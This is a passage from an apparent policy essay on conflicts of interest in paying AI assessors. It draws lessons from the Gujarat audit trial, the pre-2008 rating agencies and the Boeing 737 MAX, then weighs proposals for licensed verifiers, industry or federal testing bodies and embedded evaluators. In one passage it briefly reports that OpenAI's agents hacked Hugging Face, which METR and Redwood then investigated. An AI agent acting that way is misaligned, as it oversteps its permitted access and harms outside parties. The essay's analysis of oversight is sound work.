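Here $F$ is €500,000. If a false pass has a 10% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the assessor €2 million in fines and lost clients, the assessor's expected cost is only €200,000. Other people lose more, because the agent makes 90 more wrong payments a month than its certificate allows. At an average of €1,000 each, those payments come to over €1 million a year. Policyholders bear part of that loss, though they had no say in choosing the assessor.

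The problem can arise even if every assessor is honest. Some are stricter than others, and if vendors prefer the lenient ones, business shifts from strict firms to lenient ones.

Evaluators of advanced AI can also depend on a developer without taking its money, because only the developer can let them see its unreleased models and internal records. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), evaluators tell the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in". *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) adds that assessors may own shares in a developer or hope to work for one.

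### The Gujarat trial

The best causal evidence on how to pay auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with a high potential for pollution must submit an environmental audit every year, and each plant normally hires and pays its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in which the researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants.

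The old system had strict rules on paper. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Yet plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. That was less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors probably never took them. When an independent agency repeated the measurements at plants still under the old system, it found that 29% of audits had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

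The new arrangement had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee that covered the measurements and a modest profit.
3. A technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate their readings were when checked this way.

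False reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reductions coming from the dirtiest plants. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one. This is good evidence that the improvement came from the incentives rather than from selecting more honest auditors.

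Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. They also warn that the results may not apply to other sectors.

The trial is a fairly close model for certifying the claims agent. Several insurers could pay into a pool that assigns assessors at random, and a second team could repeat part of each assessor's work. Suppose an assessor reports no errors in 30,000 claims, although the agent gets 1 in 1,000 wrong. A second team that settles 3,000 of those claims again has a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong payment. The second team's work takes 750 hours, a tenth of the time the original work took. This check makes $q$ large, and the flat fee removes most of $F$.

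This approach suits advanced AI less well. Two agencies that sample the same chimney within a few weeks should get similar readings, but the result of an adaptive attack depends on who carries it out. If a second team finds a jailbreak that the first missed, that is only weak evidence that the first team was lenient. Random assignment also needs a large supply of interchangeable auditors, and only a handful of organisations can assess the most advanced models.

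Honest reports changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator fined or closed plants that broke the limits. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, likewise says in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside AI testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

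### Rating agencies before 2008

In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. The policy analyst Scholl describes in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* how a bank could go to a more compliant competitor if an agency's employee thought a bundle did not deserve the top grade, AAA. The agencies, which had government approval, would have lost market share immediately by refusing that grade (a large $F$), whereas the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and never threatened the agencies' survival (a small $qD$).

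Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite support this account. In one, a rating agency's team that monitored existing ratings judged loan bundles more accurately than its team that dealt with the business side, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The other study compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. Neither study randomised who paid, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat.

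Vendors of claims agents could shop for certifiers in almost the same way that banks shopped for ratings. People may be even less likely to notice a wrong certificate than a wrong rating, because a defaulted loan eventually shows that the rating was wrong, whereas many policyholders never learn that their claims were wrongly refused.

Making the buyer pay would help, but an insurer loses money when it overpays a claim and saves money when it wrongly refuses one and nobody appeals. An assessor who wants to please insurers may therefore look harder for overpayments than for wrongful refusals. Scholl also expects minimal oversight to attract some buyers of AI, because they do not bear all the risks. A pool should therefore have policyholders' representatives on its board, and its assessors should report overpayments and wrongful refusals separately.

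### The Boeing 737 MAX

A public regulator does not remove the conflict of interest if it lets the manufacturer do the assessment. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, but under a long-established system of delegation, Boeing employees did much of the assessment on its behalf.

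In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise such a fault and respond within about four seconds. A congressional investigation reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and that Boeing had not told the FAA. Airline pilots were even less prepared, since their manuals did not explain the software.

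This case does not fit the simple inequality. The crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, so $D$ was enormous, but the decision-makers were under cost and schedule pressure long before anyone knew that total. Large penalties have limited effect on people who don't expect the failure.

The closest parallel in AI is an untested assumption that people will catch the system's mistakes. The insurer may claim this about its adjusters, just as Boeing claimed it about pilots. Deliberately planting errors for the adjusters to find would test the claim. Delegation goes further in AI than it did at Boeing, because under the EU's AI Act the provider of a pricing agent assesses its own system without an outside certifier.

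After an aviation accident, professional investigators recover the wreckage and publish the cause. But when an AI agent wrongly refuses an insurance claim, the result is usually a letter and perhaps a complaint, so nobody may discover that the same false assumption caused thousands of refusals.

### Licensed verification organisations

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed in 2023 that governments should set the goals for AI safety and license private bodies to ensure that companies meet them. The nonprofit Fathom has a similar plan. As Scholl summarises it, the government sets standards for outcomes and licenses independent verification organisations. Developers that choose to take part need a certificate from one of these organisations and gain partial protection from lawsuits. A verification organisation that fails to secure the required outcomes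 can lose its licence.

Supporters expect competition to improve the science of measuring safety faster than a government agency could. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, also wants to separate technical findings from political decisions. Scholl doubts this separation would last and points out that evidence that vaccines are safe did not keep them out of politics.

Scholl's main objection is that verification organisations would repeat the history of the rating agencies by meeting only the government's minimum and competing on speed and price. Assigning them to developers at random would prevent shopping around, but Scholl argues that it would also remove the competition that was supposed to drive innovation.

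Scholl is right about the incentives, but the choice is less stark. In the second year of the Gujarat trial, auditors could earn more by being accurate even though plants could not choose them. A licensing authority could likewise give more work to organisations whose findings hold up when a second team repeats their tests. This would preserve competition wherever a repeat test has a clear right answer, as with insurance claims. For catastrophic risks from advanced models, this approach would have to wait for better tests.

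California has adopted part of the idea. In September 2026 it enacted SB 813, which provides for verification organisations, and AB 1405, which requires auditors who check compliance with state AI law to register from 2029. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that an auditor may not evaluate its own earlier work or have a financial interest that would impair its objectivity. It also may not assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, was responsible at the client for the subject of the audit. Governor Gavin Newsom has since brought forward some of the deadlines by about a year.

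Neither of California's new AI auditing laws requires a company to get an audit, but an audit can reduce its liability for harm. This makes a favourable report more valuable to the company, which under current practice still signs the contract with its evaluator. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, warned that separate Californian standards would fragment regulation.

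### An industry body or a federal agency

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, instead proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal oversight. Developers would at first voluntarily submit their most advanced models for testing, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before release in the United States.

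Hassabis argues that AI is advancing faster than people's understanding of it, so the body would need to revise its tests perhaps every three months. It would also need industry money to attract experts and run large tests. Fortune (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees FINRA, would oversee the new body too.

Pooling the money prevents any developer from taking its fee to a more lenient assessor. But the developers could still share an interest in easy tests, and if five of them each gave a fifth of the budget voluntarily, any one could threaten to leave. A compulsory levy would remove that threat. Who sits on the board also matters, and TechCentral reports that independent experts would hold a majority. In the same article, the former regulator Tom Wheeler warned that a process limited to companies gives governments "cover to appear to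 be doing something".

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wants the government itself to have the power to block or reverse a model's release, with safeguards against political favouritism. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued in June that advanced models resemble aircraft, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed. He favoured transparency rules while the risks were unclear, but now considers them clear enough for compulsory tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research. Either a public agency or private organisations authorised and inspected by the government could do the testing.

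Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the power to block as the main disagreement. Amodei's agency would have that power from the start, while Hassabis's body would begin with voluntary tests. Amodei's version is stronger on this point, since a developer is most likely to refuse voluntary testing when it expects to fail. However, the FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX but lacked independent evidence about how pilots would react. An agency that relied on developers' own tests would have the same weakness.

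Anthropic's legislative proposal would require developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would prevent developers from shopping around for them. But hiring an evaluator is itself a financial tie unless the money comes from somewhere else. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has also endorsed having companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, an idea that Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists supports.

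In September, Amodei also proposed letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies, which did not need a new law. Anthropic already published long risk reports, but Amodei wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). By November, he wanted legislation to include such evaluators alongside testing and audits (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would also place them in AI companies.

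| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat trial | Researchers, at random | Central pool | Public regulator, which can close a plant |
| Licensed verification organisations | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Nobody, since taking part is voluntary |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body runs the tests with federal agencies | Mostly the industry | The body, once passing becomes compulsory |
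| Amodei's federal agency | The agency, or an assignment system | Developers, perhaps through a pool | Government |
| Embedded evaluators, as now practised | Developer | Developer, or the evaluator's own funders | Developer |

All the AI proposals in the table focus on the most advanced models and on catastrophes, so none would send an assessor to the vendor that sells the claims agent. Bogen and colleagues warn that industry proposals may, for the same reason, miss harms to civil rights.

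### Four levels of assurance

Whoever does the assessment, readers need to know how much the assessor had to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe this. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly draw conclusions about particular systems. At the higher levels, they verify more themselves and examine the whole organisation.

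Level 1 matches the best current practice, and the group recommends it as a starting point for all developers of advanced AI. Level 2 gives auditors more access to private information and a broader view of the company's risks, and is the near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out any company deception large enough to change the audit's conclusion. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* describes this level as strong enough to support treaties between countries.

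A label like this would have helped airline passengers, who could not tell how much of the FAA's assessment Boeing had done itself. It would not fix the conflict of interest over payment, because an auditor with excellent access can still soften a report. Brundage and colleagues therefore also call for disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms and new ways to pay auditors. They want an "auditor of auditors" that can revoke an assessor's accreditation, modelled on the body that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal.

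Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption behind them stops being true, much as the claims agent's certificate lapses whenever the release changes.

### Access to people and records

In October 2026, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, received desks and company computers from Anthropic, along with roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk teams. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company fears evaluators who also work for competitors could leak the architecture.

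OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access, but the agreements OpenAI signed with four assessors in November are narrower. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* notes that they are short pilots, that the assessors cannot read the company's internal chat, and that OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. METR's first assessment covers one large training run. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

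Access to staff is less useful if the assessor cannot use what they say. Apollo Research, one of the four, may not publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may report that it declined. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but if an employee is the only source for a claim that a manager ignored a warning, Apollo cannot publish the claim unless OpenAI confirms it.

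Employees also have to feel safe talking to assessors. OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Either way, staff who have seen colleagues dismissed may say less, so an access agreement should protect employees who answer an assessor's questions in good faith.

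One incident investigation shows why the terms of an assessor's contract matter. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI after its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, but spent six there over three visits. They had noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. An assessor with a fixed two-day contract would have written its report without those transcripts.

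### Who decides what gets published

Amodei said in September that evaluators should publish their key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI agreed. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information from reports, not to approve their full text.

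Anthropic now has three tiers of evaluators. Those in the first tier need its approval to publish. Those in the second and third do not, although Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions. The evaluators may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. METR is in the third tier, and SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, is in the first.

A developer with the right to approve evaluators' reports before publication can mislead readers even if every published report is accurate. Suppose ten evaluators study a model and five find serious problems. If the developer blocks four of the five unfavourable reports, the public sees six reports, five of them favourable. If every assessment were listed in a public register before it began, readers could at least see that four reports were missing.

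It is reasonable to redact some details, such as the exact steps that break a safeguard. But the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. Amodei has said that Anthropic could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable, but Lilian Edwards, a law professor, told Krywko that redactions would be a "political and commercial question, not a technical one". An opinion article in the Financial Express suggests letting an independent security expert decide what to withhold. This is the best of the proposals because it takes the decision away from the party with the most to hide and still keeps dangerous details private.

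Evaluators may also censor themselves. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face incident and said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers an earlier study of several developers, says that any company could have withdrawn partway through for any reason. A legal right of access would help more than a promise of editorial freedom, because an evaluator could then publish a harsh report without losing future access.

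### Capture and the shortage of auditors

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. Maurice Chiodo, the mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who are given a desk and invited to Friday drinks come to see the staff as friends. Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

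Rotating auditors did not prevent false reports in Gujarat, where 29% of audits contained them despite a three-year limit. Rotation may reduce friendship between auditors and companies without changing the financial incentive. It also loses knowledge, since a new team needs time to learn how a company's systems work. A more promising approach is to keep some evaluators inside the company and have a second team, with no social ties to it, check part of their work.

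There may not be enough people for two teams. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says six people cannot audit a leading AI company (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He contrasts this with large banks, which get whole teams of examiners. Six people can still investigate one question well, but their report should list what they did not examine.

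Companies with enough staff to evaluate an AI developer often have other business with it. Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Evaluators have said in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic also asks for evaluators who do not depend on it financially.

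The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. Enron's collapse drove away the firm's clients, but this market penalty came only after thousands of people had lost jobs and pensions.

### Bodies with several jobs

Like AIUC, Hassabis's body would write the requirements and help run the tests. Combining these jobs saves time, because people who run a test learn quickly where the standard is weak. But a body that finds its standard misses an important fault has to admit its own mistake, and an auditor that wants to keep its accreditation may hesitate to point out the fault.

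A certifier that also insures what it inspects has a reason to be strict, because it pays for accidents caused by faults its inspectors miss. Koivula and Tlaie trace Germany's TÜV inspection companies to a brewery explosion in 1865, after which a group of entrepreneurs founded an association that both inspected and insured steam boilers. AIUC also sells insurance, so it could have the same incentive, but only for losses its policies cover. If a policy reimburses an insurance company for its claims agent's overpayments but pays nothing to policyholders whose claims the agent wrongly refuses, the incentive protects only the company.

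Many of the people who comment on these questions would profit from the answer. The White House Accord asks developers to use outside assessors but does not define who qualifies. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an article by the head of the audit firm Schellman, calls for minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of assessors' work. These requirements are sensible, but Schellman sells accredited AI audits that might meet them. The article also praises a new joint offering from AIUC and the American accountants' institute, and Schellman was the first auditor that AIUC accredited.

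Research on auditing has similar ties. The lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing* runs AVERI, an institute whose funders include AIUC, and some of the other authors work for AIUC, METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions. They know the work better than most outsiders, and their criticism of client-paid audits goes against some of their own interests. Their conclusion that the world needs many more audits warrants more caution, because more audits could benefit their organizations.

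### The cost for small vendors

Thorough testing costs about the same for a small vendor as for a large one. Adjusters need 7,500 hours to check 30,000 claims, which costs €375,000 at €50 an hour. A vendor with 100 customers can recover this by charging each one €3,750. A vendor with three customers would have to charge each one €125,000, which is more than the €100,000 a year that a good claims agent is worth to an insurer.

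Large companies may welcome strict rules that keep competitors out, which Bogen and colleagues call "regulatory moats". Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academics whose models are below the frontier. That exemption makes sense for catastrophic risks, which depend on a model's capabilities, but a small vendor's AI agent for handling claims can refuse a valid claim as easily as a large vendor's.

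Desai argues that requirements should match the risk. A small vendor could start with a limit of 1 error in 1,000 and a maximum payment of €500. Testing that limit takes about 3,000 claims and costs €37,500. The vendor could pay for the full test once it had more customers. Until then, the certificate would state the looser limit plainly.

A pool funded by buyers would remove the barrier more completely. If 20 insurers shared the cost of a full test and a second team's check of 3,000 claims, each would pay about €21,000, whichever vendor's agent was tested. The pool could not afford to test every product in full, so it would first run 1,000 claims through each agent, at a cost of €12,500. An agent with an error rate of 1 in 100 would almost certainly fail at that stage, and the pool would run the full test only on agents with a reasonable chance of passing.
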